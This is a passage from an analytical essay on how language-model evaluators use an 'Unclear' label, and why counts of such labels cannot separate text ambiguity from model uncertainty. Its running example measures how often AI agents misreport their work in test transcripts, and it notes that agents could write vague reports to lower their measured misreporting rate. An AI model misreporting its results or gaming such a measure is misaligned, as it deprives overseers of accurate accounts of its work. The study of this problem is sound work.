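An example from Ling and colleagues shows why such evidence is hard to interpret. The premises imply that Jack is human and therefore not a phone, so the hypothesis that Jack is a thing and an iPhone is false. GPT-5.4-nano answered "False" when it had two options. When "Uncertain" was added as a third, it wrote that the premises do not force Jack to be an iPhone and answered "Uncertain". Ling and colleagues count this as sound reasoning followed by a wrong label. But the model had missed the step that disproves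 the hypothesis and had shown only that the premises fail to prove it, so "Uncertain" was the right conclusion from what it had worked out. With only two options, a model that misses the same step may answer "False" and be marked correct.

Their other example is better evidence that adding an option changes the model's reasoning, though not that the model overrides its conclusion at the last minute. With two options, the same model linked five facts into a complete proof, but with three, it wrote that no fact directly stated one of the intermediate steps and stopped, apparently because of the extra option.

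The second piece of evidence comes from a *logit lens*, which converts a model's internal state after each layer into a prediction of the next word. Ling and colleagues applied it to three versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model with 33 layers. When the prompt listed UNKNOWN as a permitted answer, that word's score rose mainly in the last eight layers. At the final layer, the rise on a logarithmic scale was 11.7 in the version trained on example answers, 5.4 in the base version and 0.6 in the version trained by rewards alone.

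A word's score should rise when the prompt adds it as an answer option, so the rise alone is weak evidence of overriding. The probe also compared UNKNOWN with the other two answers combined. It did not check whether the correct answer scored higher than the incorrect one in the middle layers, and Ling and colleagues concede that they inferred this part of their claim indirectly. The score also could not reliably identify needless abstentions. On average, it differed by at most one unit between items on which the model abstained and items it got wrong even with two options. The large differences between the three versions are more informative, because they suggest that training affects how readily a model answers UNKNOWN.

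### Training, size and difficulty

A comparison of Gemma 4 models supports that suggestion. Ling and colleagues tested four sizes, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which is trained further to follow requests. In the two smallest sizes, tuning raised both accuracy and needless abstention. On FLD, each extra point of accuracy came with 0.8 to 1.5 extra points of abstention. In the two largest sizes, tuning still raised accuracy, but the gap in abstention between the base and tuned versions largely closed. This was partly because the larger base models abstained more than the smaller ones, but the larger tuned models, the kind people use as evaluators, also abstained less than the smaller tuned models.

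Ling and colleagues suggest that the problem begins with the training examples. In some, a model declines to answer because the question has no answer, and in others because the question is too hard. The approved reply is the same in both cases, so the model may learn that "Unknown" is acceptable whenever the reasoning becomes difficult. This explanation is plausible and fits the finding that abstention rose with the number of steps in a proof (a correlation of 0.32). However, they did not examine any training data to test it, and abstention could exceed 20% even for proofs of one to three steps.

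The exact percentages may not carry over to other evaluators. The three commercial models are lightweight versions built for speed and low cost, and the Gemma results suggest that a larger model would abstain less. Ling and colleagues also added a note that the models performed very differently from the public versions when a partner company hosted them on its own machines. The researchers were still investigating why.

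### How many of the abstained items could the models solve?

The best evidence for the option effect comes from Ling and colleagues, who took the items on which a model had chosen "Unknown" and required it to answer True or False. It was right about 66% of the time, so they concluded that the abstentions reflect "a bias rather than an inability".

A model that knew nothing would still be right half the time. Let k be the share of abstained items that the model can really solve, and suppose that it guesses on the rest. Then:

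0.66 = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 0.32

On this reading, the models could solve about a third of the items and were guessing on the rest. Ling and colleagues derive the same figure in an appendix, with a range from 5% to 67% across the six combinations of model and dataset.

The 5% figure is for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, where the rerun accuracy was 52.5%, no better than chance. This combination produced about a third of all the abstentions. Ling and colleagues present it as their clearest case against genuine uncertainty, because the model abstained on more items (69.4%) than it had answered correctly with two options (61.9%). But 61.9% isn't far above chance either. By the same formula, the model could solve about 24% of the items and guessed on the other 76%. It abstained on a similar share, so its abstentions may reflect its uncertainty rather well.

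Ling and colleagues call 32% a "strict lower bound", but the true value could be lower or higher. The formula assumes that a model either can solve an item or guesses with a 50% chance of being correct. If it instead had a 66% chance of being correct on every item, the rerun would look the same, but k would be 0. If faulty reasoning made it correct on only 40% of the items it couldn't solve, k would be 43%.

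The model also had extra help in the rerun. It was given its previous answer, followed by a message telling it to pay more attention and stating that the item "can be reasoned out". Some items may have needed that second attempt.

The original two-option test contained no such encouragement, so it allows a rough check. If the third option left accuracy on the other items unchanged, the whole loss of 19.8 points comes from the 34.5% of items on which the models abstained. They had then originally answered 19.8/34.5, or 57%, of those items correctly, which makes k about 15%. The same calculation gives an accuracy between 55% and 60% for every row of the table. The assumption may be wrong, since the option could also have changed the other answers, but this check provides no evidence that a third is too low.

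The option effect is probably real, because rerun accuracy was clearly above chance in four of the six combinations, and the encouraging message can't have supplied answers that the model had no means of finding. But most of the abstentions may well have come from model uncertainty. A single item can't show which cause applied, because a lucky guess looks the same as an answer the model could already work out. Every item had a definite answer, so none of the abstentions came from ambiguity in the text.

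### Firm labels on open texts

Evaluators also make the reverse error, answering Yes or No when the text leaves the question open. This lowers the share of Unclear labels, and the error can't be detected from the label alone.

Some evaluators almost never use a third option. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians and nine language models mark answers to 3,800 medical questions as Correct, Incorrect or Abstain. Five of the nine models had written the answers, each answering every question. The physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest group of questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two evaluators that agreed best with the physicians, did not abstain on any of the 19,000 answers.

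On the 200 questions that all ten physicians marked, Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the physicians' consensus on about 12% of answers, about as often as an individual physician disagreed with the other nine. It gave a firm Yes or No on every one of those answers, so a hospital that used abstentions to choose which answers a physician should check would have caught none of them. The two smallest evaluators abstained most, at 6.4% and 4.2%, and agreed least with the physicians. One of these two abstained less on hard questions than on easy ones.

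These figures don't show whether the evaluators could detect ambiguity, because the rubric reserved Abstain for raters who lacked the medical expertise to judge and required vague answers to be marked Incorrect. The prompt also described each model as a medically knowledgeable person, which gave it little reason to choose Abstain. Ling and colleagues' models chose the third option for a third of the items, while these two never chose it. The models and tasks were different, but how the rubric describes the option probably explains part of the gap.

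Reviews of medical trials, where reviewers have a label for missing information, provide more direct evidence. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health*, gave GPT-4o the Cochrane questions about risk of bias for ten trials. Some of these questions are about allocation concealment, which means keeping the people who enrol patients from knowing which treatment comes next. GPT-4o frequently answered "yes" when a trial's paper didn't describe any concealment, although it could have answered "no information". It relied on hints, such as the phrase "prospective RCT" or the name of a well-known hospital. The Cochrane guidance allows some inference from circumstances, but Li and colleagues judged that these hints did not amount to evidence.

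Overall agreement between GPT-4o and the human reviewers still looked good, with a weighted kappa (another index of agreement beyond chance) of 0.778. This is partly because Li and colleagues scored "yes" as 1, "no information" as 0.5 and "no" as 0, so a "yes" in place of "no information" counted as half the disagreement of a "yes" in place of "no". This scoring treats missing information as an answer halfway between yes and no, so the index understates how often an evaluator guesses when information is missing.

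An evaluator can also fill a gap from memory. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) describes a test for this. The test first asks a model whether it knows of a real person with a certain name. It then asks the model to label the occupation, country, age and gender of the person in a short text, using only what the text states or clearly implies, and to choose "cannot_determine" otherwise. If the text gives a famous name but no occupation, a model that supplies one may be right about the famous person, but the label is still wrong because the text doesn't support it. Checking the label against facts about that person would not reveal the mistake.

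### Ambiguity collapse

The open texts so far have lacked information. When a word in the rubric has several defensible meanings, a firm label can hide a choice between them. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the name *ambiguity collapse* for cases in which a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally decide. For example, an Iowa school district asked ChatGPT which of its library books contained "sex acts", because a law prohibited such books. Some passages in the Bible allude to sex acts. If the model answers only Yes or No for the Bible, the district doesn't learn that it is a borderline case.

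Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this harm the *loss of residuals*, where residuals are items that fall between two categories or fit none. They matter in research because hard cases often lead a team to revise its categories. If an evaluator labels the skipped-tests transcript No without flagging it, the investigator may never notice that the rubric lacks a rule about skipped tests.

A more detailed rubric helps only up to a point, because a word can still have borderline cases after the rubric defines it. Agreement between evaluators doesn't prevent the problem either. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that if every model settled a contested term in the same way, the collapse into one reading would be harder to notice, because that reading would look like the only correct one.

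Their argument is conceptual. They did not measure how often collapse occurs, and they accept that models often have to pick one interpretation to be useful. If an investigator has chosen one definition of "misreport" and wants the evaluator to apply it, ignoring other definitions is not a problem. It becomes a problem when nobody has chosen a definition. An Unclear label reduces this problem only if the evaluator uses it for contested cases, and Ling and colleagues' results suggest that evaluators can also use it for cases that are difficult.

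### Errors in both directions

Both errors occur together in a small dataset from Leucuța and colleagues. Four models answered the 11 QUADAS-2 questions for each of ten papers on diagnostic tests, with "unclear" as an option. On average, 73% of their answers were correct and had a sound justification. The study dates from 2025 and newer models may do better, but the pattern of errors is still informative.

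The human experts answered "unclear" 15 times in 110, or 13.6%. The four models together answered "unclear" 58 times in 440, or 13.2%. Judged by the shares alone, the models recognised unclear reporting almost perfectly. The individual answers, counted from the published table, look much worse:

| | Models answered "unclear" | Models gave another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experts answered "unclear" | 33 | 27 |
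| Experts gave a firm answer | 25 | 355 |

The models gave a firm answer 27 of the 60 times the experts found the paper unclear. Fourteen of those answers were about whether the study had enrolled a consecutive or random sample. Leucuța and colleagues found that models sometimes took the lack of a stated sampling method as evidence that the sample was neither consecutive nor random. A model could also miss that a paper hadn't reported the time between two tests, and rate the risk of bias as low.

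Of the 25 needless "unclear" answers, 18 concerned blinding, which means that the person who interprets one test doesn't know the result of the other. Models sometimes failed to infer that a blood measurement is too objective for such knowledge to affect it, or that one test took place before the other and so could not have been influenced by it. The experts could settle these questions by reasoning from the paper.

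The shares matched because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, which might not happen in another set of papers. The models' "unclear" share would probably have been higher than the experts' with more questions about blinding, and lower with more questions about sampling. An Unclear share can therefore be too high or too low as a measure of ambiguity, and even when it is about right, many of the texts labelled Unclear may not be ambiguous.

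## Why the label counts cannot separate the two causes

The investigator's 1,000 transcripts received 120 Yes, 680 No and 200 Unclear labels. Many different collections of transcripts, labelled by evaluators of very different quality, would produce the same counts. Anywhere from none to all of the Unclear labels could come from ambiguous texts.

### From true states to labels

Suppose that each transcript is clearly Yes, clearly No, or ambiguous, and let π(Yes), π(No) and π(ambiguous) be the shares of transcripts in each state. The evaluator's label for a transcript may not match its state. A *misclassification matrix*, M, lists the probability of each label for each state. For example, M(Unclear | Yes) is the probability that the evaluator returns Unclear for a transcript that is clearly Yes.

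The share of Unclear labels, p(Unclear), is then the sum of three terms:

- M(Unclear | Yes) × π(Yes)
- M(Unclear | No) × π(No)
- M(Unclear | ambiguous) × π(ambiguous)

The shares of Yes and No labels are sums of the same form, and the three equations are usually written together as p = Mπ. In the sum for Unclear labels, text ambiguity contributes only the term with π(ambiguous). The other two terms come from the evaluator, through model uncertainty or the option effect. The investigator can observe only the total of the three terms.

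*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives this equation for any number of categories and simulates the distortion that M can cause. In their simulation, 250 of 1,000 conference papers deserved a "Weak Accept", but a judge that favoured the middle of the scale gave that grade to about 312. The equation requires every item to have one true category, so Lee and colleagues assume that human readers agree or have a fixed procedure for resolving their disagreements. To apply the equation to Yes/No/Unclear labels, an investigator has to treat "ambiguous" as a true category and decide in advance how to tell which texts belong in it.

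The equation has too many unknowns to solve from the counts alone. The three shares in π add up to 1, so two of them are free. The three probabilities for each state in M also add up to 1, which leaves two free numbers per state and six in total. That makes eight unknowns, but the label shares give only two independent equations.

### Three collections with the same counts

The table shows three collections that fit the running example. A "hidden Yes" is a transcript that is clearly Yes but that the evaluator labelled Unclear.

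| | Perfect evaluator | 100 hidden Yes | 180 hidden Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly Yes | 120 | 220 | 300 |
| Clearly No | 680 | 780 | 700 |
| Ambiguous | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear Yes texts labelled Unclear | 0% | 45% | 60% |
| Clear No texts labelled Unclear | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| Labels (Yes / No / Unclear) | 120 / 680 / 200 | 120 / 680 / 200 | 120 / 680 / 200 |

With the perfect evaluator, all 200 Unclear transcripts are ambiguous, like the one with two skipped tests, so replacing the model would not reduce the Unclear share. In the other two collections no text is ambiguous, and every Unclear is a mistake by the evaluator. The prevalence of misreporting is 22% in the collection where 100 Unclear transcripts should have been labeled Yes, and 30% in the one where 180 should have been. With the perfect evaluator, 12% of transcripts are clear cases of misreporting, and whether to count any of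 the ambiguous 20% depends on what the investigator means by prevalence.

Every Yes and No label in these collections is correct. If those labels can also be wrong, the counts are consistent with any prevalence. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves this for evaluators that answer Yes or No, and the proof also works with three labels. For example, an evaluator that ignores the text and returns Yes 12% of the time, No 68% and Unclear 20% will produce the observed shares whether the true prevalence is 0%, 50% or 100%.

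Some natural ways of ruling out the useless evaluator don't work, although nobody expects an evaluator to be that bad. Assuming that texts with the property get at least as many Yes labels as texts without it doesn't exclude this evaluator, which gives both groups the same number. Asking the same model repeatedly, or asking several models, doesn't exclude it either, because the labels may share the same errors. Chen and colleagues also show that a larger collection of texts doesn't help. A method's 95% confidence intervals must average at least 95 percentage points wide to be valid for every possible evaluator.

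The missing information has to come from outside the labels, usually from a calibration set, which is a sample that trusted readers have also labelled. An investigator can use it to estimate M and then solve for π, or at least put bounds on the prevalence.

The problem is worst for rare properties. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers a violation that occurs in 0.1% of content. If the evaluator wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items, about half of everything it flags is harmless. Unclear labels can make prevalence even harder to estimate. An evaluator that gives firm answers for 99% of 100,000 posts might return 100 Yes and 1,000 Unclear. Even if all its firm labels are correct and no post is ambiguous, the prevalence could be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.1%.

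### Why one confidence score is not enough

Suppose an investigator also asks the evaluator for probabilities, and it gives a 50% probability of Yes for each of the 200 Unclear transcripts. If the transcripts are all ambiguous, this could be an accurate prediction that half of careful readers would answer Yes. If the correct answer is Yes for 100 of them, 50% is just as accurate. So even a perfectly calibrated probability can't distinguish these two cases. If the correct answer is Yes for 180 of them, 50% is badly wrong, but the investigator can't discover that without the true answers.

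Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) similarly point out in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that a model's answers may vary from one run to the next because the question has no single answer, because the model lacks knowledge, or both. For example, "What is the capital of this country?" has no single answer when nobody has said which country.

In practice, the number may not measure how unsure the evaluator should be. In the dice experiment, Lail also asked the model how confident it was in each prediction, from 0 to 100. Its confidence averaged 90.9 when the description gave no information about a die and 0.4 when the description gave only a weak hint. The predictions were about equally inaccurate in both cases.

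Probabilities from several models contain more information than a single score. A standard way to use them relies on *entropy*, which measures how undecided a probability is. If q is the probability of Yes, its entropy in bits is:

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

This is 0 when q is 0% or 100%, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when q is 50%. If ten models each give a probability for the same transcript, the entropy of their average splits exactly into two parts:

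total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information

Expected entropy is the average of the ten models' own entropies. Mutual information is what remains, and Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, attribute it to disagreement between the models. (The name refers to how much one learns about the predicted label from knowing which model made the prediction.)

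| Probabilities of Yes from ten models | Average | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten give 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Five give 30%, five give 70% | 50% | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Five give 0%, five give 100% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An investigator who records only the average can't tell these rows apart. Recording all ten probabilities shows whether each model is undecided or confident models disagree.

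Researchers often treat expected entropy as the aleatoric part of uncertainty and mutual information as the epistemic part. But ten models could all be at 50% on a text that isn't ambiguous, and five could be at 0% and five at 100% without any of them having misread the text.

Ten models may all give 50% because they all lack the same knowledge. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a simple example. Someone tosses a fair coin and hides the result. For one kind of input, the correct label equals the hidden result, and for every other input, the label is an unrelated coin flip. If the training examples include none of the first kind, well-trained models will all give 50% when asked about it. Their mutual information is 0, even though the question has an answer that a single example of that kind would reveal. Ten evaluators might likewise all be unable to work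 out which of two test runs came last.

Models can disagree confidently because the text is ambiguous. Five models might read "Cheesehead" as a friendly nickname and five as a slur, each with full confidence. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that mutual information measures conflict more than ignorance. That fits this case well, because the models conflict although none has misread the sentence.

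Which part of the entropy is more useful depends on the purpose. Bernardino and Aparicio simulated groups of 3 to 50 classifiers, with reviewers who could check only 10% of the cases. Reviewers caught a share of the errors 13 to 65 percentage points lower when they started with the cases on which the classifiers disagreed most than when they started with those with the highest total entropy. Disagreement can be high even when the average prediction is confident and correct. The classifiers were simulated, so the size of the gap may differ for real evaluators.

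Lail got the opposite result on a different task, deciding where extra expert labels would most improve predictions of how people answer. When a tenth of the 3,113 sentence pairs went to experts, choosing them by their epistemic part removed 83% more error than choosing them by total entropy. But choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels did about as well, so the result is weak evidence that the split had found what the model didn't know.

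### Four ways to count an Unclear

An investigator who wants a single percentage has to decide how to handle the Unclear labels. Each of the four common choices is correct only if a certain number of the Unclear transcripts are really Yes.

| Treatment | Estimated prevalence | Yes among the 200 Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 120 / 800 = 15% | 30 |
| Count them as No | 120 / 1,000 = 12% | 0 |
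| Count each as half a Yes | 220 / 1,000 = 22% | 100 |
| Count them as Yes | 320 / 1,000 = 32% | 200 |

An investigator who drops the Unclear transcripts and uses the resulting 15% as an estimate for all 1,000 is assuming that misreporting is exactly as common among the Unclear transcripts as among the rest. That is hard to believe if agents that misreport their results also tend to leave confusing records. If the evaluator is perfect, 15% is the exact rate of misreporting among transcripts with a clear answer, and the investigator should describe it that way.

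Counting Unclear as No gives the share of transcripts in which the evaluator found misreporting. This is reasonable for reporting only established cases, but misleading if readers take 12% as the rate at which agents misreport. Counting Unclear as Yes gives a worst-case rate, which an investigator may want when missing a case is dangerous. Counting each Unclear as half a Yes gives the correct rate for the collection in which the true answer is Yes for 100 of the Unclear transcripts. When that number is 180, the true prevalence is 30%, and none of the four treatments gives that figure.

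The choice matters even more when we compare agents. Suppose the same evaluator labels 1,000 transcripts from a second agent and returns 160 Yes, 800 No and 40 Unclear.

| Treatment | First agent | Second agent | Agent that looks more honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 15.0% | 16.7% | First |
| Count as No | 12.0% | 16.0% | First |
| Count as half | 22.0% | 18.0% | Second |
| Count as Yes | 32.0% | 20.0% | Second |

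The ranking reverses although the labels are the same. If h is the share of Unclear transcripts that are really Yes, and h is the same for both agents, their true counts are equal when:

120 + 200h = 160 + 40h, so h = 0.25

The first agent is more honest if h, the share of Unclear transcripts that are hidden Yes, is below 25%, and the second is more honest if h is above 25%. But h cannot be estimated from the label counts, and it may differ between the agents, for example if one agent's Unclear transcripts are mostly ambiguous and the other's are mostly hidden Yes. Counting Unclear as No also gives agents an incentive to write reports too vague to check, because doing so can lower their measured rate of misreporting.

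### Unclassified papers in literature screening

Researchers have disagreed about this choice in studies of literature screening. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, and it begins by screening titles and abstracts to decide which papers to read in full. *Transforming literature screening* (Delgado-Chaves, Jennings and colleagues, 2025) compared the decisions of 18 language models with those of human reviewers for three medical reviews. In the largest review, which had 4,501 papers, six models each failed to classify between two and six papers. The tables comparing the models' decisions with the humans' leave those papers out.

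Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, object to leaving out papers that the model couldn't classify. In a real review, a person would have to look at such a paper, so it would go on to the next round just as an included one does. They recommend counting it as a positive, which is a true positive if the paper is relevant and a false positive if it isn't.

In this study the choice made almost no difference. Madeyski and colleagues reprint the counts for one of the affected models, Llama3-Athene 70B. Comparing them with the counts for models that classified every paper shows that all five of the model's unclassified papers were irrelevant. Counting those five as positives would raise its false positives from 82 to 87 and lower the share of its selected papers that were relevant from 36.4% to 35.1%. The share of relevant papers that it found would stay at 27%. Delgado-Chaves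 and colleagues state that their overall percentages account for the unclassified papers, because a second person would have to review them.

The study is more useful for showing how varied the causes can be. Some papers were dropped as unclassified because a model began its reply with a phrase such as "Here is the output in the requested format", which the software couldn't process. Fixing the software would remove this cause, which is neither text ambiguity nor model uncertainty. Other records reached the models without an abstract. Delgado-Chaves and colleagues report that the models would then answer "false" to every criterion, so the missing text was in effect counted as a No, which could exclude the paper.

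Madeyski and colleagues found that only 3 of 29 screening studies reported how often models gave no valid answer. They recommend that researchers report this rate, the suspected cause and the rule for handling the affected papers. Their own rule suits screening because a person reads each unclassified paper, but it would be a poor way to estimate how many papers are relevant, as the five irrelevant ones illustrate.

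### Are the two causes really distinct?

A critic could object that text ambiguity and model uncertainty aren't separate, because "ambiguous" only means that nobody has yet supplied enough context or a good enough model. If a transcript breaks off before the tests finish, attaching the test log may make the label a clear Yes. If ten evaluators don't settle on a label, a better evaluator might pick up a detail that determines the answer.

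Work on aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty supports the objection. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) argues that the two are not absolute notions. Two groups of data points may overlap when a researcher measures one feature but separate when the researcher adds another, which removes uncertainty that had looked permanent. The paper quotes Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), who hold that the terms are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis". *JUCAL* (2026) also notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a richer model can explain variation that a simpler one treats as noise.

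Researchers disagree about how to classify uncertainty even in a simple case. If someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, the predictions will stay poor however much data they collect. *Position* (2025) describes two schools of thought. One calls the remaining uncertainty aleatoric, because more data can't reduce it for that kind of model. The other calls it epistemic, because a curve would fit better.

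There are good reasons not to define the two causes by whether someone could remove the uncertainty. Young argues that "reducible" has no meaning until we specify what further data someone may collect. In the coin example, more training examples of the usual kind don't help, but one example of another kind settles the question. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) likewise treats the source of an uncertainty and whether it can be reduced as separate questions.

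Text ambiguity and model uncertainty have different sources. A text is ambiguous only relative to a fixed rubric and group of readers. Attaching the test log creates a new source text. Even if the new text has a clear answer, the original is still ambiguous, and an evaluator that saw only the original was right to return Unclear.

A better model can change an Unclear to a Yes in two ways. It may cite evidence in the transcript that rules out No, such as a timestamp that every earlier reader overlooked. If careful readers accept the evidence once they see it, the text was never ambiguous, and the earlier Unclear labels came from model uncertainty. Or the model may just pick one of two defensible readings, in which case the text is still as ambiguous as before.

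The objection does show that a set of agent runs has no single ambiguous share. Two investigators who study the same 1,000 runs, one with the test logs and one without, may find different values of π(ambiguous), and both can be correct. Adding context can also replace one cause with the other. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* notes that extra features reduce aleatoric uncertainty but increase epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit. Similarly, a log of several thousand lines may answer a question that the transcript left open, but the evaluator has to find the answer. If it fails, it will return Unclear again, and the counts will not change.

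## Asking the evaluator why it is unsure

If the counts don't show why an evaluator returned Unclear, an investigator can ask the evaluator. The rubric can include a separate label for each cause, or the investigator can ask a follow-up question after each Unclear. Both methods take little effort and work with any model, but they depend on the evaluator giving the right reason. An evaluator that can't work out which test run came last may also fail to notice that the transcript contains the answer.

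### A label for each cause

In the study of 1,000 invented transcripts, the single Unclear label could become three:

| Label | When the evaluator should use it | What the investigator does next |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear: rubric | The text shows what happened, but the rubric doesn't settle whether it counts | Add a rule to the rubric |
| Unclear: text | The evidence is missing or contradictory | Look for more records, and report the transcript as undetermined if there are none |
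| Unclear: evaluator | The text and rubric seem to settle the answer, but the evaluator can't work it out | Pass the transcript to a stronger model or an expert |

The transcript with two skipped tests belongs under "Unclear: rubric", and one that ends before the tests finish belongs under "Unclear: text". An evaluator that finds two test runs and can't match them to versions of the code should choose "Unclear: evaluator". After adding a rule for skipped tests, the investigator should relabel all 1,000 transcripts, because the evaluator may have answered Yes or No for others that have them.

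A wrong reason for an Unclear label can do more harm than no reason. Suppose the evaluator labels the skipped-tests transcript "Unclear: evaluator" even though the rubric allows two defensible answers. A stronger model may then pick one of them, and the gap in the rubric goes unnoticed. Wrongly blaming the rubric is easier to catch, because an investigator who tries to write the missing rule will find that the rubric doesn't need one. To make these checks faster, the rubric can require the evaluator to state the two competing readings, name the missing record or identify the step it couldn't complete.

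In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) use part of this scheme in content moderation, where models screen online material for policy violations. The models answer "no", "yes", "inconclusive_evidence" or "inconclusive_definition". The evidence label covers problems such as missing context or an ambiguous video frame, and items that receive it go to a senior reviewer. That helps only if the reviewer has more information than the model had or can make better use of the same information. The definition label covers cases that the policy omits or defines inconsistently, and the response is to change the policy or train the model further.

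Bachar and colleagues call missing evidence aleatoric and policy gaps epistemic, but both are text ambiguity by the definitions used here. Neither label covers cases where an answer is there but the model can't find it. To catch those cases, the system relies on a separate statistical model, which uses the probabilities of the four labels, the stated confidence and the two inconclusive labels to predict whether the moderator's answer is correct. Items whose answers have a low predicted chance of being correct go to a person. Bachar and colleagues report that this combination gives a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than existing uncertainty measures. That result doesn't show that the inconclusive labels identify the cause of the uncertainty correctly, because a label can help predict errors even if the cause it gives is wrong.

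### Can models name the right cause?

In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues tested this directly. Their benchmark, UA-Bench, contains over 3,500 questions from six datasets, and 18 models answered them without web search or other tools. Some questions require obscure facts and others require long mathematical reasoning. Many have no single answer because they are subjective ("What do people who are born deaf hear when they think?") or are maths problems that lack essential information.

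The prompt allows three outcomes. A model should answer only if it is very confident. It should output "data uncertain" if even the best possible reasoner with all available knowledge couldn't find a single answer, because the question is ambiguous or incomplete. It should output "model uncertain" if it believes an answer exists but isn't confident of producing it without tools.

For the unanswerable questions, the correct output is always "data uncertain". No question has "model uncertain" as its fixed label, because a problem that is too hard for one model may be easy for another. Ren and colleagues treat "model uncertain" as the correct output for the answerable questions that each model failed. Under this scoring, a model that gives a wrong answer has also failed to recognise its own limits.

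Each model gets an F1 score for each of the two labels. An F1 score combines precision (how often the label is correct when the model uses it) with recall (how many of the cases that deserve the label receive it). Let a be the share of unanswerable questions that the model labels "data uncertain", and b the share of its failed answerable questions to which it gives the same label. The recall is a. The precision is a/(a + b), because the scoring gives the two groups of questions equal weight. The score then simplifies to:

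data-uncertain F1 = 2a / (1 + a + b)

For the other label, let c be the share of failed answerable questions that the model labels "model uncertain", and d the share of unanswerable questions to which it gives that label:

model-uncertain F1 = 2c / (1 + c + d)

These formulas give the scores a model would get if it could not distinguish between causes of uncertainty. If it answers only the questions it can solve and labels all the others "data uncertain", then a and b are both 1, and its data-uncertain score is 66.7%. If it instead chooses between the two labels with equal probability, it scores 50% on both.

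| | Data-uncertain F1 | Model-uncertain F1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "data uncertain" | 66.7 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Coin toss | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, knowledge | 72.0 | 29.0 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o, knowledge | 78.2 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning | 82.5 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 70.4 | 84.8 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-235B with thinking, reasoning | 68.1 | 0.0 | 34.1 |

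Ren and colleagues conclude that models can often recognise a flawed question but have trouble recognising their own limits, citing Gemini 3 Flash as an example. The claim about limits is well supported, since Gemini's two scores together imply that it output "model uncertain" for only 17% to 24% of the answerable knowledge questions it failed. For the rest, it either gave a wrong answer or labelled the question "data uncertain". The claim about flawed questions is weaker, because Gemini's score of 72.0 is only slightly better than the 66.7 that a model gets by always choosing "data uncertain", and its average score is about the same as the coin's.

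Other models did much better. GPT-4o had the best average on knowledge questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 had the best on reasoning questions. Answering more questions correctly didn't guarantee a better score. Gemini scored lower than GPT-4o on knowledge questions, although it answered 32.3% of the answerable ones correctly and GPT-4o only 10.4%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

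Ren and colleagues also read some of the reasoning and found that models mistook missing information in a question for their own uncertainty, and the reverse. One problem asks for the total chocolate Marissa and Ruiz make in 12 hours, but only compares their amounts without giving either one. Models often introduced a symbol for the missing amount, failed to find its value and output "model uncertain". Another question asks which joke somebody removed from Wikipedia's "Dragon" page on a leap day before 2008. Models that didn't know the answer frequently called the question "vague" or "unverifiable", although it has a definite answer. An evaluator that has missed a line in a long test log could similarly report that the transcript is incomplete.

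Splitting the uncertainty label seems to have few side effects. On one set of knowledge questions, Ren and colleagues compared the new prompt with one that allowed only a plain "I don't know". The two models they examined used the two uncertainty labels, taken together, about as often as "I don't know". Accuracy was also similar under the two prompts across the benchmark. An investigator can therefore probably split an Unclear label without getting many more Unclear answers overall.

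### Longer reasoning and special training

Qwen3-235B comes in an ordinary version and a "thinking" version, which produces a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The thinking version was slightly more accurate on the reasoning questions (80.0% against 78.9%), but its model-uncertain score was 0.0, compared with 84.8 for the ordinary version. Whenever the thinking version failed an answerable question, it gave a wrong answer or labelled the question "data uncertain".

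Ren and colleagues suggest that models trained for strong reasoning learn to treat every problem as solvable, and therefore attribute their failures to the question. This explanation fits wrong answers better than "data uncertain" labels, because a model that treats every problem as solvable has no reason to conclude that one isn't. Thinking did help the smaller Qwen3-32B on knowledge questions, raising its average score from 64.6 to 69.0, but it lowered the model's score on reasoning questions from 64.5 to 48.9. In content moderation, Bachar and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step inflated their confidence and made it a worse guide to their accuracy. More reasoning may help an evaluator find the answer, but it doesn't necessarily improve the evaluator's account of why it failed.

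Special training improved that account considerably. Ren and colleagues built a training set of 5,000 maths problems. They left 2,852 problems answerable, used a language model to remove essential information from 554, and had it make 1,594 so hard that solving them reliably would require a calculator or code. They then trained two small models by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several responses and a score for each determines which ones become more likely. The scores were:

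- +1 for a correct answer or the correct uncertainty label
- 0 for "model uncertain" when that was not the correct label
- −1 for anything else

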